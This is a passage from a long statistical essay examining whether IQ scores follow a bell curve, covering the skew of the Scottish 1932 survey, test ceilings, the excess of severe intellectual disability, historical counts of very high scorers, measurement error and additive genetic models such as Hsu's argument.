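Pooling boys and girls doesn't cause the skew. Deary and colleagues report that the two groups had almost the same mean score in the 1932 survey, but the boys' scores were slightly more spread out, with an SD of 14.9 compared with 14.1 for the girls. Two normal curves with those SDs and the same mean would add up to a symmetrical curve, with an excess kurtosis of only about 0.01.

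Johnson and colleagues suggest that the Scottish distribution is a mixture of two curves, each roughly normal. The larger describes ordinary variation in intelligence, and the smaller describes children affected to varying degrees by the genetic and environmental conditions that cause intellectual disability. Adding the smaller group gives the whole population a longer lower tail and pulls the mean below the peak. A follow-up paper, *A Role for the X Chromosome in Sex Differences in Variability* (2009), supports the model with genetic evidence. The X chromosome seems to carry a disproportionate share of the genes known to be involved in intellectual disability. Because boys have only one X chromosome, they have no second copy to compensate for a faulty gene on it, so the smaller group should contain more boys than girls.

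A mixture can produce the right shape, but the second group would have to be surprisingly large. Suppose the main group is centred on 105. If 3% of children belonged to the second group, roughly the share with an intellectual disability, their average IQ would have to be −62 to bring the overall mean down to 100. If a fifth of children belonged to it, their average would have to be 80, which is possible, and the skew of the whole population would be about −0.44 if the two groups had equal SDs. But a fifth is far more than the share of children with any recognised disability. The model would work only if the same conditions also lowered the scores of many children whom nobody would call disabled.

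### Did the test compress the top?

A shortage of hard questions could also produce this shape. The highest possible score on Thomson's main test was 76. Deary and colleagues added each child's score on it to the results of two short picture tests, which the survey had included for children who couldn't read. In the first, children had a minute to write the correct number under drawings of objects such as doors and wheelbarrows, and the designers expected most of them to get everything right. Tests like these separate weak pupils from average ones, but give good and excellent pupils much the same score. When Deary and colleagues converted the totals into IQs, the top band was 130 to 140, while the lowest began at 50.

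A test ceiling at 140 would not explain the lean by itself. On a normal curve, only 1 child in 260 scores above 140, and recording all of those children as 140 would lower the mean by 0.02 points. To explain the lean, the test would have to compress scores gradually, starting well below the maximum.

Fairly mild compression of high scores would be enough to shift the peak. Suppose that ability follows a normal curve and that the test records 115 correctly but records 130 as 125 and 145 as 131. At the low end it stretches scores instead, recording 85 correctly but 70 as about 65. If the distortion changes smoothly between these points, the mean stays at 100 and the most common score moves to 105. The peak moves easily because the normal curve is nearly flat there, only 5% lower at 105 than at 100.

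So we can't tell from the Scottish scores alone whether the skew comes from the children or the questions. The Stanford–Binet had much more room at the top, with recorded IQs of up to 170 in McNemar's sample. The skew in that sample was close to zero, and in Burt's screened sample the two halves differed in spread by only 0.6 points. This suggests that the upper half isn't naturally as compressed as it looks in the Scottish scores. But both samples had lost children from the low end, so they don't show that the whole population is symmetrical.

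Most likely, both explanations are partly right. There are extra children with very low scores, but too few to explain the 5-point gap between the mean and the peak, and the test probably caused much of the rest. A survey using a test with many very hard questions could separate the two explanations. If the mixture model is right, scores above the peak should still look like the upper half of a normal curve. If compression is the cause, the peak should move back towards 100.

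### The surplus at the low end

The normal curve fails most clearly among people with severe intellectual disabilities. Lionel Penrose, a British geneticist, compared the number of such people with the number the curve predicts, assuming an SD of 15. The predictions imply that his categories, whose names doctors no longer use, covered IQs below about 20 and from about 20 to about 50. Burt's paper on the abelard website gives the percentages from Penrose's 1954 book.

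| Approximate IQ | Observed | Predicted by the normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | 0.04%, or 1 in 2,500 | 0.000004%, or 1 in 25 million |
| 20 to 50 | 0.4%, or 1 in 250 | 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700 |

There were about 10,000 times as many people in the lowest group as the curve predicts, and almost seven times as many in the next. The official statistics of the time were poor. Burt complained that they included only people whom the authorities had formally identified, and often gave the number as a share of the whole population instead of the relevant age group. Errors like these could affect the smaller surplus, but they can't explain a factor of 10,000.

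In principle, a test maker could remove even this surplus by respacing the bottom of the scale, so family studies give better evidence that it is real. If very low IQs had the same causes as ordinary differences in IQ, the siblings of low scorers should also score below average, and the lower the person's score, the lower the siblings' scores should be.

Suppose that siblings' IQs correlate at 0.4. On a normal curve, people with IQs below 70 average 64, which is 36 points below the mean. Their siblings should average 0.4 × 36, or about 14, points below the mean, which is an IQ of about 86. By the same calculation, the siblings of people with an IQ of 35 should average about 74.

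The first prediction is about right, but the second is badly wrong. *Thinking positively*, a study of the genetics of high intelligence, gives an average IQ of about 85 for siblings of people with mild intellectual disability, but close to 100 for siblings of people with severe disability. Whatever lowers the IQ of a severely disabled child usually doesn't affect the rest of the family.

Reichenberg, Cederlöf and colleagues (2015), in *Discontinuity in the genetic and environmental causes of the intellectual disability spectrum*, tested this idea on more than a million pairs of siblings and 9,000 pairs of twins. They found that mild disability, defined as the lowest 3% of the IQ distribution, has much the same causes as differences within the normal range, while severe disability, the lowest 0.5%, has different causes. *Advances in understanding*, a review of the genetics of intellectual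 disability, links the most severe cases to large chromosomal faults, lack of oxygen around the time of birth, infections before birth and damage to blood vessels, any one of which can do more harm than hundreds of small disadvantages combined.

The siblings' average of 85 shows that people with mild disabilities mostly belong to the ordinary distribution, and that only the severe cases need a separate explanation. It doesn't show that mild disability is genetic, because siblings usually share a home, a neighbourhood and a school as well as many of their genes, and any of these could lower the whole family's scores.

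A later study of medical diagnoses reached a similar conclusion. Lichtenstein and colleagues identified 37,787 people with intellectual disability in a population of more than four million and looked at how often their relatives had it too, as summarised in *The origins of intellectual disability* (Plomin, 2022). Severe and profound disability again had distinct causes, including mutations that neither parent carries. The other 90% of people with a diagnosis had mild or moderate disabilities, and Plomin places them at the low end of the normal distribution.

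It isn't clear where the separate causes begin. *Advances in understanding* defines moderate disability as an IQ of 40 to 55, which overlaps with the range where Penrose found almost seven times too many people. If his figures are roughly right, some people with moderate disabilities must also belong to the surplus. There is probably no sharp boundary, and single causes with large effects become steadily more common as IQ falls.

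A very small number of people can greatly change a distribution's skew and kurtosis. If people with an IQ of 35 are added to a normal population until they make up 0.4% of the total, the mean falls by only about 0.3 points, but the skew becomes −0.24 and the excess kurtosis becomes 0.82. Those figures are close to those Burt reported after removing the children he thought had non-genetic disabilities. His sample also had too many high scorers, so leftover cases of severe disability can't be the whole explanation, but we couldn't tell that from skew and kurtosis alone. Including or excluding a few dozen children can also determine whether the scores in a survey of several thousand fit a normal distribution.

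A single mutation or injury can take 60 points off a child's IQ, but no single cause is known to add 60. *Genetics and intelligence differences* suggests this may be because any one of many mutations or injuries can disrupt normal development, whereas high intelligence requires everything to work properly. If that is right, the two tails have partly different causes, and the surplus at the low end gives us no reason to expect one at the high end.

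### Raw scores and recent samples

Raw scores on many ordinary tests are further from normal than any of these IQs. In *The Unicorn, The Normal Curve, and Other Improbable Creatures*, Micceri (1989) collected the distributions of 440 achievement tests and psychological measures, all from large samples. Every one differed significantly from the normal curve. Their tails ranged from as light as those of a uniform distribution, where every score in the range is equally common, to as heavy as those of a double exponential, which has an excess kurtosis of 3. Micceri described 31% of the distributions as extremely lopsided.

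Micceri's result is a good reason not to assume that any set of scores is normal, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence. Many of his distributions came from school tests, and others had nothing to do with ability. School tests are often easy for most pupils, because teachers want to check that they have learned the material, so scores pile up near the maximum. Frederic Lord found in 1955 that scores on 48 aptitude, admissions and certification tests mostly had longer lower tails and lighter tails overall than a normal curve, as we would expect when a test has a lowest and a highest possible score. Burt and McNemar found heavier tails than normal, so their results and Lord's don't support each other, although people sometimes cite both against the bell curve.

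Statistical significance is also a poor guide to how far scores depart from a bell curve. With a sample of tens of thousands, researchers can detect departures too small to matter, while with a few hundred people they can miss large ones.

*Is IQ normally distributed (i.e., is it really a ‘bell curve’)?* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024) is a recent example of the second problem. The researchers gave a set of mental tasks to 1,853 people recruited online and calculated each person's IQ as a weighted average of the task scores, without forcing the results into a bell shape. They then used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the share of people below any given score and the share a normal curve predicts. The gap was 0.019, or about 2 percentage points, which could easily have arisen by chance.

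This is good evidence that the normal curve describes the bulk of their sample, but it can't rule out a distribution like Burt's. With 1,853 people, a difference is significant only if it is larger than about 0.03. Burt's distribution differs from a normal curve by about 0.02 at most, because nearly all of the extra people are in the tails and they make up a tiny share of the population. People with severe intellectual disabilities are also unlikely to sign up for online studies. Erceg and colleagues add that averaging many task scores tends to produce a bell shape anyway, so they can't say how much of the shape comes from intelligence itself.

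Recruitment can also make the IQs in a sample look less normally distributed than those in the population. *A longitudinal resource for population neuroscience of school-age children and adolescents* found that the IQs of its volunteers in China were not normally distributed. The researchers attributed this partly to recruitment, because the project attracted well-educated parents who cared a great deal about education.

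Some very large samples can't show whether intelligence follows a bell curve. *Thinking positively* describes the scores of Swedish military conscripts as normally distributed, but these scores were stanines, which run from 1 to 9. Test makers usually set stanines to give each score to a fixed share of people, with about 4% at the top and 20% in the middle, so the scores would look much the same whatever the distribution of ability. Among the conscripts, 5% got a 9, which covers every IQ above about 125.

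### Is the middle fat?

Perhaps one to three more people in every hundred have IQs near the average than a normal curve predicts, and correspondingly fewer have IQs between about 10 and 35 points away from it. A normal curve puts 49.5% of people between 90 and 110. The Type VII curve that Burt fitted to his sample puts about 52% there, and a curve of the same type with the excess kurtosis that McNemar found would put about 51% there.

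Nobody would notice this in everyday life, where people overestimate the crowding because they tend to live and work with others like themselves. Small studies would usually miss it too. In a sample of 500, an extra 3% is 15 people, and the number scoring between 90 and 110 typically varies by about 11 from one sample to the next.

Even the small excess may have little to do with minds. In the American data, mixing children of different ages could have produced all of it. In the Scottish data, scores cluster above the average instead of around it, and the test questions may have caused much of that.

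## Are there more very high scorers than the curve predicts?

Some psychologists, and many advocates for gifted children, believe the normal curve underestimates the number of very high scorers as well as very low ones. If they are right, extreme ability is less rare than the argument for a ceiling assumes. Their evidence comes mostly from searches for gifted children, which found far more IQs above 170 than a normal curve predicts.

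### The case for a surplus

In a study published in 1925, Lewis Terman looked for Californian schoolchildren with Stanford–Binet IQs of 140 or more. *Possible Sampling Bias in Genetic Studies of Genius* (Keating, 1975) reports that he canvassed a school population of 168,000 and found 649. According to Burt (1963, reproduced by abelard), 6.7% of the children Terman selected had IQs of 170 or more, which is about 43 children. A normal curve with a mean of 100 and an SD of 16, the figure Terman later gave for the Stanford–Binet, predicts one such child in a population of that size.

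Leta Hollingworth, another American psychologist, searched New York City and found at least a dozen children with IQs above 180. Her search wasn't exhaustive, so she may have missed some. Burt calculated the rate as about 20 per million, while Hollingworth thought the normal curve would produce fewer than one per million.

Burt took up the subject after a question in Parliament. The Minister of Education had estimated that "little more than one or two in a million" children had IQs of 175 or above, and headmasters protested that they had met more than that in their own schools. Burt extended the Type IV curve he had fitted to his 4,523 schoolchildren and estimated nearly 77 per million, compared with 3 or 4 per million on a normal curve.

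The comparison figure of three or four per million is wrong, because it applies to 4.5 SD above the mean, an IQ of about 168. With an SD of 15, an IQ of 175 is 5 SD above the mean, and the normal curve puts only about 0.3 people per million that high. Burt's claim is therefore much stronger than it seemed, since 77 per million is about 270 times the normal figure instead of about 20 times. Among eight billion people, his curve implies roughly 600,000 with IQs of 175 or above, compared with about 2,300 under the normal curve.

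Burt's sample was too small to confirm his estimate. At 77 per million, the expected number of children with an IQ of 175 in a sample of 4,523 is about 0.35, so the estimate depends on the formula he chose and on scores much closer to the average. He tried to support it with other counts, but these varied widely. In Oxford he found six such children among about 1,600, and nearly all of the six attended one preparatory school for the children of university teachers. In Liverpool he found none in a group almost eight times as large from the public elementary schools. He found some elsewhere in the city and estimated just under 30 per million overall. He based a London estimate of about 90 per million on eighteen boys at secondary schools.

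He also counted famous men. He judged from childhood records that five men born in the British Isles between 1801 and 1830, including John Stuart Mill and Lord Kelvin, had IQs of about 200. He found about 75 men of similar eminence in the *Dictionary of National Biography*, out of some 2.5 million who had lived to 45. He doubled the number to allow for talent lost to poverty, and lowered the borderline from 200 to 175 in case the period had been unusually productive. This gave 60 per million above 175, which he considered close to his curve's prediction. But other equally reasonable adjustments would have given many different numbers, and he had to assume that eminence indicates a high IQ.

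### How the searches found so many

Terman and Hollingworth used ratio IQs, whose spread varies with age. If the SD at some age is 19.5, a normal curve puts 20 children per million above 180, the rate Burt calculated for Hollingworth's search. On a modern deviation scale, those children would score about 162.

Uncertainty about the SD affects Terman's results too. Keating calculated that Terman should have found about 1,042 children above 140 if the SD was 16, but only 267 if it was 13.5, the value Keating inferred from a report on the original 1916 test. The 649 children Terman found could therefore be fewer or more than the curve predicts, depending on the SD, which nobody had calculated when he began.

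The children Terman found had an average IQ of 151. On a bell curve with an SD of 16, children above 140 should average 145. Keating attributes the difference to Terman missing many children between 140 and 150. Terman suspected that the ones he missed were less advanced at school, or were shy or lazy. He also searched mainly in cities and suburbs, where high scores tend to be more common.

If Terman's search missed children near the borderline, that would explain the high average but not the 43 children above 170. A higher average in California and an SD that varied with age could explain a good part of that number. Burt noted that the average IQ in Californian cities was said to be 4 or 5 points above the national average. Suppose that the average was 104.5, and that half the children were at ages with an SD of 13 and half at ages with an SD of 19. A normal distribution at each age would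 then produce about 24 children above 170 instead of one. These assumptions can't be exactly right, because they also predict about 2,900 children above 140, over four times as many as Terman found. But they show that a mixture of normal curves can easily produce many more very high scorers than a single curve predicts.

The number of high scorers found also depends on where researchers look. Burt's six Oxford children are useful evidence about the families of university teachers but show very little about England as a whole. In London he first counted 23 high-scoring boys, but three had come to the city for their education, so he had to remove them before estimating a rate for Londoners.

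Old norms also add high scorers, because average performance on intelligence tests rose through much of the twentieth century (the *Flynn effect*). Scores among very able American pupils seem to have risen about as fast as everyone else's. If performance has risen by 6 points since a test's norms were collected, people who would score 154 on current norms will score 160. That shift is barely noticeable in the middle of the distribution, but about five times as many people will reach 160 as the normal curve predicts, and about seven times as many will reach 175.

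### What representative samples show

Researchers can avoid these problems by counting high scorers in samples not selected for ability. Warne, Godwin and Smith (2013), in *Are There More Gifted People Than Would Be Expected*, found ten large representative datasets in public data and published research. Most contained about as many gifted people as a normal curve predicts, or fewer. This is better evidence than the early searches, and it contradicts Burt's first London survey, in which 3.24% of children scored at least 2 SD above the mean instead of the expected 2.3%.

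But a distribution can match the normal curve at 130 and still have many more people at 160 than the curve predicts, as in the earlier example of an invented population with two spreads. Even large samples contain very few people with IQs that high. The WISC-V norming sample had 2,200 children, and if the normal curve is right, only about one such sample in 14 would include a child at 160 or above. If the true number above 145 were twice what the curve predicts, the sample would contain about six such children instead of three, but even if the curve were right, six or more would appear by chance in about one sample in 12.

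Raiford and colleagues report that 16 of the 2,200 children scored 150 or above on at least one composite, a score that combines several subtests. The curve predicts about one such child per composite, and the WISC-V has more than a dozen composites, so 16 is not clearly a surplus.

There is probably no large surplus up to an IQ of about 145. Beyond 160, nobody has tested enough unselected people to know.

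### The true score behind a 160

Measurement error makes it even harder to count exceptionally able people. A person's *true score* is the average she would get if she could take many equivalent tests without learning from them. A test's *reliability* is the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true scores. If the reliability is 0.95 and both true scores and errors follow normal curves, then the expected true score of someone who scores 160 is

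100 + 0.95 × (160 − 100) = 157

The expected true score is lower than 160 because far more people have true scores just below 160 than just above it. About 17 times as many people have true scores near 155 as near 165, so someone who scores 160 is much more likely to have a true score of 155 and good luck on the test than a true score of 165 and bad luck. With a reliability of 0.95, the true scores of people who score 160 have an SD of 15 × √(0.95 × 0.05), or about 3.3 points. Only about 18% of these people have a true score of 160 or more.

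Real tests are about this accurate. The sample *WISC-V Score Report* gives a standard error of 3 points for the Full Scale IQ, which implies a reliability of 0.96. The tables from Raiford and colleagues make a similar correction. For a nonverbal score of 160, the 90% confidence interval is 152 to 162, centred on 157.

Measurement error produces more scores of 160 than the curve predicts when people take several tests and report only their best result. If everyone took two tests that correlate at 0.8 and kept the higher score, about 1.8 times as many people would have a 160. Error doesn't have this effect by itself, because the people in the norming sample had lucky and unlucky days too.

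The correction also depends on true scores following a normal curve. If the upper tail is heavier than normal, more people have true scores above 160 than the curve predicts, and the expected true score of someone who scores 160 is closer to 160 than the correction suggests.

### Scores above the norming sample

Raiford and colleagues extended the WISC-V norms, raising the maximum subtest score from 19 to 28 and the maximum composite score to 210. They derived the new scores from the original norming sample and 108 highly gifted children whom psychologists had already tested, and kept the scale consistent with the normal curve.

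On the Similarities subtest, a child explains how two things are alike and can earn up to 46 points. The table shows how the extended norms score a child who has just turned nine.

| Points earned | Scaled score | Distance above the mean | Children the normal curve predicts at or above this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 19 | 3 SD | 1 in 741 |
| 41 or 42 | 22 | 4 SD | 1 in 31,600 |
| 45 | 25 | 5 SD | 1 in 3.5 million |
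| 46 | 26 | 5.33 SD | 1 in 21 million |

On paper, a perfect score is six times rarer than a score one point lower. The norming sample had about 200 children for each year of age, so the test makers can't have observed how rare a perfect score is. They extrapolated from lower scores by assuming a normal curve, so we can't use the extended scores to test that assumption. The tables give every composite score from 155 to 210 the same percentile rank, "above 99.9".

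Extended norms still help distinguish between very able children. Raiford and colleagues describe a nine-year-old who reached the ordinary maximum on seven subtests. With the extended norms, her verbal score rose from 155 to 180, showing a strength that wasn't visible in the ordinary tables, but her Full Scale IQ rose only from 146 to 154. Among the 108 gifted children, whom psychologists had picked for exceptional ability, the average Full Scale IQ rose from 134.9 to 136.3 and the highest from 156 to 162, still far below 210.

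### A claimed IQ of 276

In July 2024, the World Mind Sports Council, which organises memory competitions, announced that YoungHoon Kim of South Korea had the highest IQ in the world. Song (2024), in *South Korean recognized as person with world's highest IQ*, reported the score as 276. Vice's *The 'World's Smartest Man' Absolutely Hates Me* later reported that the council's president had never seen evidence of the score, that Kim declined to provide any, and that none of the experts the reporter consulted accepted the score.

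An expert who asked to remain anonymous told Vice that the number probably came from a score of 210 on an unpublished-standard test with a norming sample of 32 people. On a scale with an SD of 15, 210 is 110 points above the mean. Some older tests used an SD of 24, and converting the score to that scale gives

100 + (110 ÷ 15) × 24 = 276

Both numbers correspond to 7.33 SD above the mean, a level the normal curve predicts for about 1 person in 9 trillion. A sample of 32 people would usually include no one above 145, so it can't support either number. Kim may well be very able, and one of the test enthusiasts Vice consulted estimated his IQ at 160 to 172 from other results.

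Older records have similar problems. Guinness dropped its "Highest IQ" category in 1990 because the scores were unreliable, according to Riot IQ's *Who Is Kim Ung-yong?*, a page from a company that sells IQ tests. Kim Ung-yong, a Korean prodigy born in 1962, got his famous score of 210 in early childhood.

### Different in degree or in kind?

Even if nobody can count the most able people, researchers can ask whether these people belong to the same distribution as everyone else. Most people with severe intellectual disabilities don't, since their siblings have average IQs. If high intelligence also had separate causes, the siblings of very able people might be close to average too.

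*Thinking positively* (Shakeshaft and colleagues, 2015) tested this with Swedish military records of about 360,000 pairs of brothers and 9,000 pairs of twins, all tested at about 18. The researchers selected men in the top 5%, with IQs above 125, and looked at how their brothers had scored.

| Relationship to a man in the top 5% | Average IQ | Chance of also being in the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Identical twin | 121 | 45% |
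| Fraternal twin | 114 | 25% |
| Other brother | 112 | 21% |

The selected men averaged about 130, and their ordinary brothers were about 40% as far above the mean. We would expect this if high scorers had more of the advantages that other people have. The researchers estimated that genetic differences accounted for about 40% of the gap between the top group and the population average, and that much of the rest came from environments that brothers share.

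The results also count against the American psychologist David Lykken's suggestion that genius depends on rare combinations of genes that work only together. Identical twins share the whole combination, but other siblings almost never do, so identical twins should be more than twice as similar as fraternal twins. Among the high scorers, the correlations were 0.70 for identical twins and 0.48 for fraternal twins, a ratio of about 1.5. But Lykken was thinking of people much further out than the top 5%, and the Swedish scores put an IQ of 126 and an IQ of 170 in the same category. Shakeshaft and colleagues acknowledge that a higher cut-off might give different results.

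*A genome-wide association study for extremely high intelligence* (2018) used a much higher cut-off, comparing the DNA of 1,238 people from the top 0.03% with that of 8,172 people not selected for intelligence. The genetic influences on extremely high intelligence correlated at 0.86 with those on IQ in the general population, where 1 would mean they were the same. So the genetic differences behind extremely high intelligence seem to be largely the same as those behind ordinary differences in IQ.

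The paper gives their average IQ as about 170. A deviation IQ that high would be remarkable, because on a normal curve with an SD of 15, the top 0.03% starts at about 151 and averages about 155. But the 170 may come from a different scale, so it isn't good evidence of a surplus of very high scorers.

Spain et al. (2016) looked for individual protein-changing gene variants linked to extremely high intelligence and found none that held up when checked. Among the variants with weaker links, fewer rare ones than expected were associated with high intelligence, which suggests that rare variants of this kind more often lower intelligence than raise it. The study could have missed a few variants with large benefits, but it found no sign of a counterpart to the single mutations that cause severe disability.

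### Whether differences within the top 1% matter

The top 1% of IQs begins at about 135 and extends beyond 160, so it covers at least as many points as the range from 100 to 125. Some people suspect that score differences this high up reflect only test-taking, and that extra ability has no practical effect above some threshold.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the American psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, has followed thousands of very able people. Children of about 12 or 13 took the SAT, a university admissions test for much older pupils. Warne (2012), in *History and Development of Above-Level Testing of the Gifted*, explains that a test for an older group has a higher ceiling, so it can spread out the scores of children who would all get nearly everything right on a test for their own age.

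One analysis covered 1,975 people who had scored in the top 1% as children. About twenty years later, those with higher childhood scores were more likely to have doctorates, patents, high incomes and tenured posts at leading universities. Another group of 320 people had scored in the top 1 in 10,000 in mathematical or verbal reasoning before age 13. By age 38, 142 of them (44%) had a doctorate, compared with about 2% of American adults. Many had senior positions in business, medicine, law or science.

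These results are hard to reconcile with a threshold at the top 1%, but they don't prove that higher ability caused the greater success. A high score at 12 can get a child into special courses or persuade a school to let her skip a year. The *‘SMPY’ directory*, a list of papers about the study, includes one on whether skipping a grade affects later work in science and engineering. Universities also use the SAT to choose students, so children who do well on it early have an advantage in admissions later. High scorers' parents may also be richer, better educated or more ambitious for them, and the children may like mathematics more.

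A mathematics score is also not the same as an IQ. In a random sample of 95,650 American tenth-graders, those gifted at mathematics also did well on a wide range of other tests, but their abilities were more specifically mathematical than other pupils'. Some of what the study attributes to exceptional intelligence may therefore come from a narrower talent that suited the careers it counted.

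## Genetic causes: why many small effects give a bell curve, and how far they could add up

Geneticists think thousands of genetic differences affect intelligence, nearly all with tiny effects. If those effects simply add up, they should produce something close to a bell curve. The physicist Stephen Hsu has argued that they would also allow for people far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived.

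### Fisher's additive model

In the early 1900s, many biologists doubted that Mendel's laws of inheritance could explain a trait like height. Mendel's pea plants were either tall or short, whereas people come in every height in between. Mendel himself had suggested, as Turelli notes in *Fisher's infinitesimal model* (2017), that a trait can look almost continuous if many heritable factors affect it. Karl Pearson tried a version of this idea in 1903, but it predicted that relatives would be less alike than they are.

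The English statistician Ronald Fisher (1918), in *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance*, developed a more general version. Each genetic factor adds a certain amount to the trait or subtracts it, and factors can differ in how large their effects are and how common they are. In its simplest form, the *additive model* is

score = average + effect of factor 1 + effect of factor 2 + … + effect of environment

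Fisher combined the spread from separate causes by squaring the SD that each one produces, because the squares add up if the causes are independent. He named the squared SD the variance. If one cause alone would give IQs an SD of 9 points and another, independent cause alone would give them an SD of 12, the two together give an SD of 15 rather than 21, because 9² + 12² = 15².

He then showed that the total approaches a normal curve as the number of factors grows. With a hundred times as many factors, the skew is a tenth as large and the excess kurtosis a hundredth. The same happens within a family, because each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. According to *The infinitesimal model with dominance* (2022), the genetic part of a trait is normally distributed among the children of the same two parents.

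### Why sums form a bell

Suppose each genetic factor is a coin flip and a person's score is the number of heads. Ten coins can land in 1,024 equally likely sequences. Only one of these has ten heads, while 252 have five, and about two-thirds have four, five or six. High scores are rare because few sequences produce them, not because anything stops people from scoring higher.

This is an example of the *central limit theorem*. The sum of many independent influences is approximately normal if none of them causes a large share of the total variance. The coins don't have to be fair or equally important. If each coin has a 10% chance of landing heads, the number of heads among ten coins has a clearly lopsided distribution, with a skew of 0.84, but with 10,000 coins the skew is only 0.03. Schooling, illness and chance events in the womb can add up in the same way, so a bell curve isn't evidence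 that a trait is genetic.

With more coins, the highest possible score lies more SDs above the mean. Each fair coin has a variance of ¼, so 100 coins have a variance of 25 and an SD of 5 heads, while 10,000 coins have a variance of 2,500 and an SD of 50 heads. A hundred times as many coins produce only ten times as much spread, because lucky and unlucky tosses mostly cancel out. But the gap between the mean and the highest possible score grows a hundredfold, from 50 heads to 5,000. The maximum is therefore about 3 SDs above the mean with 10 coins, 10 SDs with 100 coins and 100 SDs with 10,000.

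Scores produced this way have a ceiling, although the normal curve has none. Some people reach it when there are only a few coins, but nobody comes close when there are thousands.

### What would bend the curve

Genetic effects might multiply instead of adding up. Suppose we toss 100 coins and each head raises a person's score by 3%. Someone with 15 more heads than average, which is 3 standard deviations, would score 56% above the typical person, but someone with 15 fewer would score only 36% below. The result is a log-normal curve, with a long upper tail. IQ scores don't have a tail like that, but normalising the scores would have removed it. Effects that multiply on one scale add on a logarithmic scale, so whether genetic effects on intelligence add or multiply depends partly on the choice of units.

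Rare variants with large effects also distort the bell curve by adding people with severe disabilities to the low end, but they hardly affect the rest of it. *The differential effects of common and rare genetic variants on cognitive performance* cites an estimate that rare variants in the protein-coding parts of DNA account for 1% of the variance in adult cognitive performance. A variant that lowered IQ by 15 points would account for the same amount if one person in a hundred carried it.

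*Assortative mating*, the tendency of people to have children with partners like themselves, widens the curve without changing its shape much. Children of two high scorers tend to inherit helpful variants from both parents, and children of two low scorers tend to inherit harmful ones. Suppose genes account for half the variance in IQ, and people who used to choose partners at random begin to choose by ability, so that partners' IQs correlate at 0.4. Over many generations, the SD would rise from 15 to about 16 points, which would roughly triple the number of people above 160 on the old scale. The change would no longer show in the scores once test makers normed a new test and set the SD back to 15.

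### Why harmful variants persist

If higher intelligence helped our ancestors survive and have children, natural selection has been removing the genetic variants that lower it, while mutations have kept producing new ones. Geneticists call the resulting equilibrium *mutation-selection balance*.

Let μ be the chance that a normal copy of a gene mutates into a harmful one in each generation, and let *s* be the proportion by which a harmful copy reduces its carriers' number of children. If harmful copies make up a small share *q* of all copies, mutation increases that share by about μ per generation and selection reduces it by about *sq*. The share stops changing when these are equal, so

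q = μ ÷ s

Suppose that one in 100,000 copies of a gene mutates each generation. If the mutation halves the number of children its carriers have, its frequency will settle at 1 in 50,000. If it reduces that number by only 0.1%, its frequency will settle at 1%. Slightly harmful variants can therefore become fairly common, while seriously harmful ones stay very rare. Thousands of genes affect the brain, so everyone probably carries many slightly harmful variants.

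This explains rare variants better than common ones. A particular letter of DNA mutates only about once in 100 million copies. A harmful letter could reach a frequency of 10% this way only if it reduced its carriers' number of children by as little as about one in ten million, and chance would easily outweigh such a small effect. Common variants that lower IQ probably became common by chance, or because they had a compensating benefit.

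Selection may also not have favoured the highest possible intelligence. Hermisson, Hansen and Wagner (2003), in *Epistasis in Polygenic Traits and the Evolution of Genetic Architecture*, modelled traits under *stabilising selection*, which favours intermediate values, with mutation continually adding variation. If greater intelligence had drawbacks for our ancestors, such as a need for more food, some of the variants that raise it may be rare for that reason.

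### Hsu's argument for unused variation

Hsu (2014), in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, argues that the genetic variants people already carry could combine to produce someone as far beyond the mathematician John von Neumann as von Neumann was beyond an ordinary person. His argument relies on three premises, some better supported than others.

The first is that thousands of variants affect intelligence. Hsu compared the DNA of several thousand people in pairs and estimated that a difference of 1 SD in ability went with about 40 additional differences in DNA, from which he calculated that there were roughly 10,000 variants. But the random error in his method was 50 to 100 differences, larger than the 40 he estimated, so he treated 10,000 as an approximate upper bound. His better evidence that the number was large was that early genetic studies had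 found so few variants with noticeable effects. Later studies with far more people have found hundreds of relevant locations in the genome, all with small effects.

The second premise is that the effects mostly add up. If they do, relatives should resemble each other roughly in proportion to the genes they share. Hsu cites a correlation of 0.77 for identical twins raised apart and almost exactly half that, 0.38, for ordinary siblings raised apart, although these figures come from only 87 and 144 pairs. He also notes that cattle breeders successfully predict traits such as milk yield by adding up the effects of many variants.

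The third is that the harmful version of a variant is usually the rarer one. In Hsu's data, two people with low scores tended to differ at more places in their DNA than two people with high scores. We would expect this if low scorers carry more rare variants, because two people are unlikely to carry the same ones. For example, if there are 10,000 variants, two people who each carry 1,100 harmful ones will differ at about 1,960 places, while two who each carry 900 will differ at about 1,640.

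These premises let us calculate how far above the mean someone with no harmful variants would be. For simplicity, we assume that a person either has a variant or doesn't, that all 10,000 variants have equal effects, and that people inherit them independently. If *N* is the number of variants and *p* is the frequency of the harmful version, people carry *Np* harmful variants on average, with an SD of √(*Np*(1 − *p*)).

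| Frequency of the harmful version | Average number carried | 1 SD | Distance of someone with none above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 50 variants | 100 SD |
| 10% | 1,000 | 30 variants | 33 SD |
| 1% | 100 | 10 variants | 10 SD |

Hsu's figure of 100 SD leaves out the effect of frequency, as he acknowledges. The 10% frequency he uses elsewhere in the paper would give 33 SD. If there were only 1,000 variants, all the distances would be about a third as large, and at a frequency of 1% the maximum would be 3 SD above the mean, which many people already exceed. So Hsu's conclusion requires many variants that are also fairly common.

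The table is also calculated as if genes account for all the variance in IQ. If they account for half of it, one genetic SD is only 10.6 IQ points, and 33 SD is about 350 points instead of 500. Unequal effects lower the maximum further, because a few larger variants add a lot to the variance but not much to the total. If the effects follow an exponential curve, with many small effects and progressively fewer large ones, the maximum is about 250 points above the mean, or 17 SD. That is about half of 33 SD but nearly three times the 6 SD that Hsu guesses for von Neumann.

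Nobody would get such a combination by luck. If there are 10,000 variants and the harmful version of each has a frequency of 10%, the chance that someone has none of the harmful versions is about 1 in 10^458. Hsu argues that deliberate selection could produce such combinations.

### What breeders have achieved

Plant breeders have already moved a trait this far. In 1896, C. G. Hopkins of the University of Illinois began selecting maize for the amount of oil in its kernels. According to *From Means to QTL* (Dudley 2007), breeders over the next century measured the oil in individual ears and usually kept about one in five. In one strain they kept the ears with the most oil, and in another those with the least.

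The original maize was 4.7% oil. After 100 generations, the high-oil strain was 22.4% oil, and its oil content was still rising. After only 61 generations, the two strains already differed by 34 times the original SD, and both were outside the range of unselected maize. But Hsu quotes the geneticist James Crow as putting the gap at 32 SD after more than 100 generations. Since the gap kept growing after generation 61, the two figures are presumably based on different estimates of the original SD.

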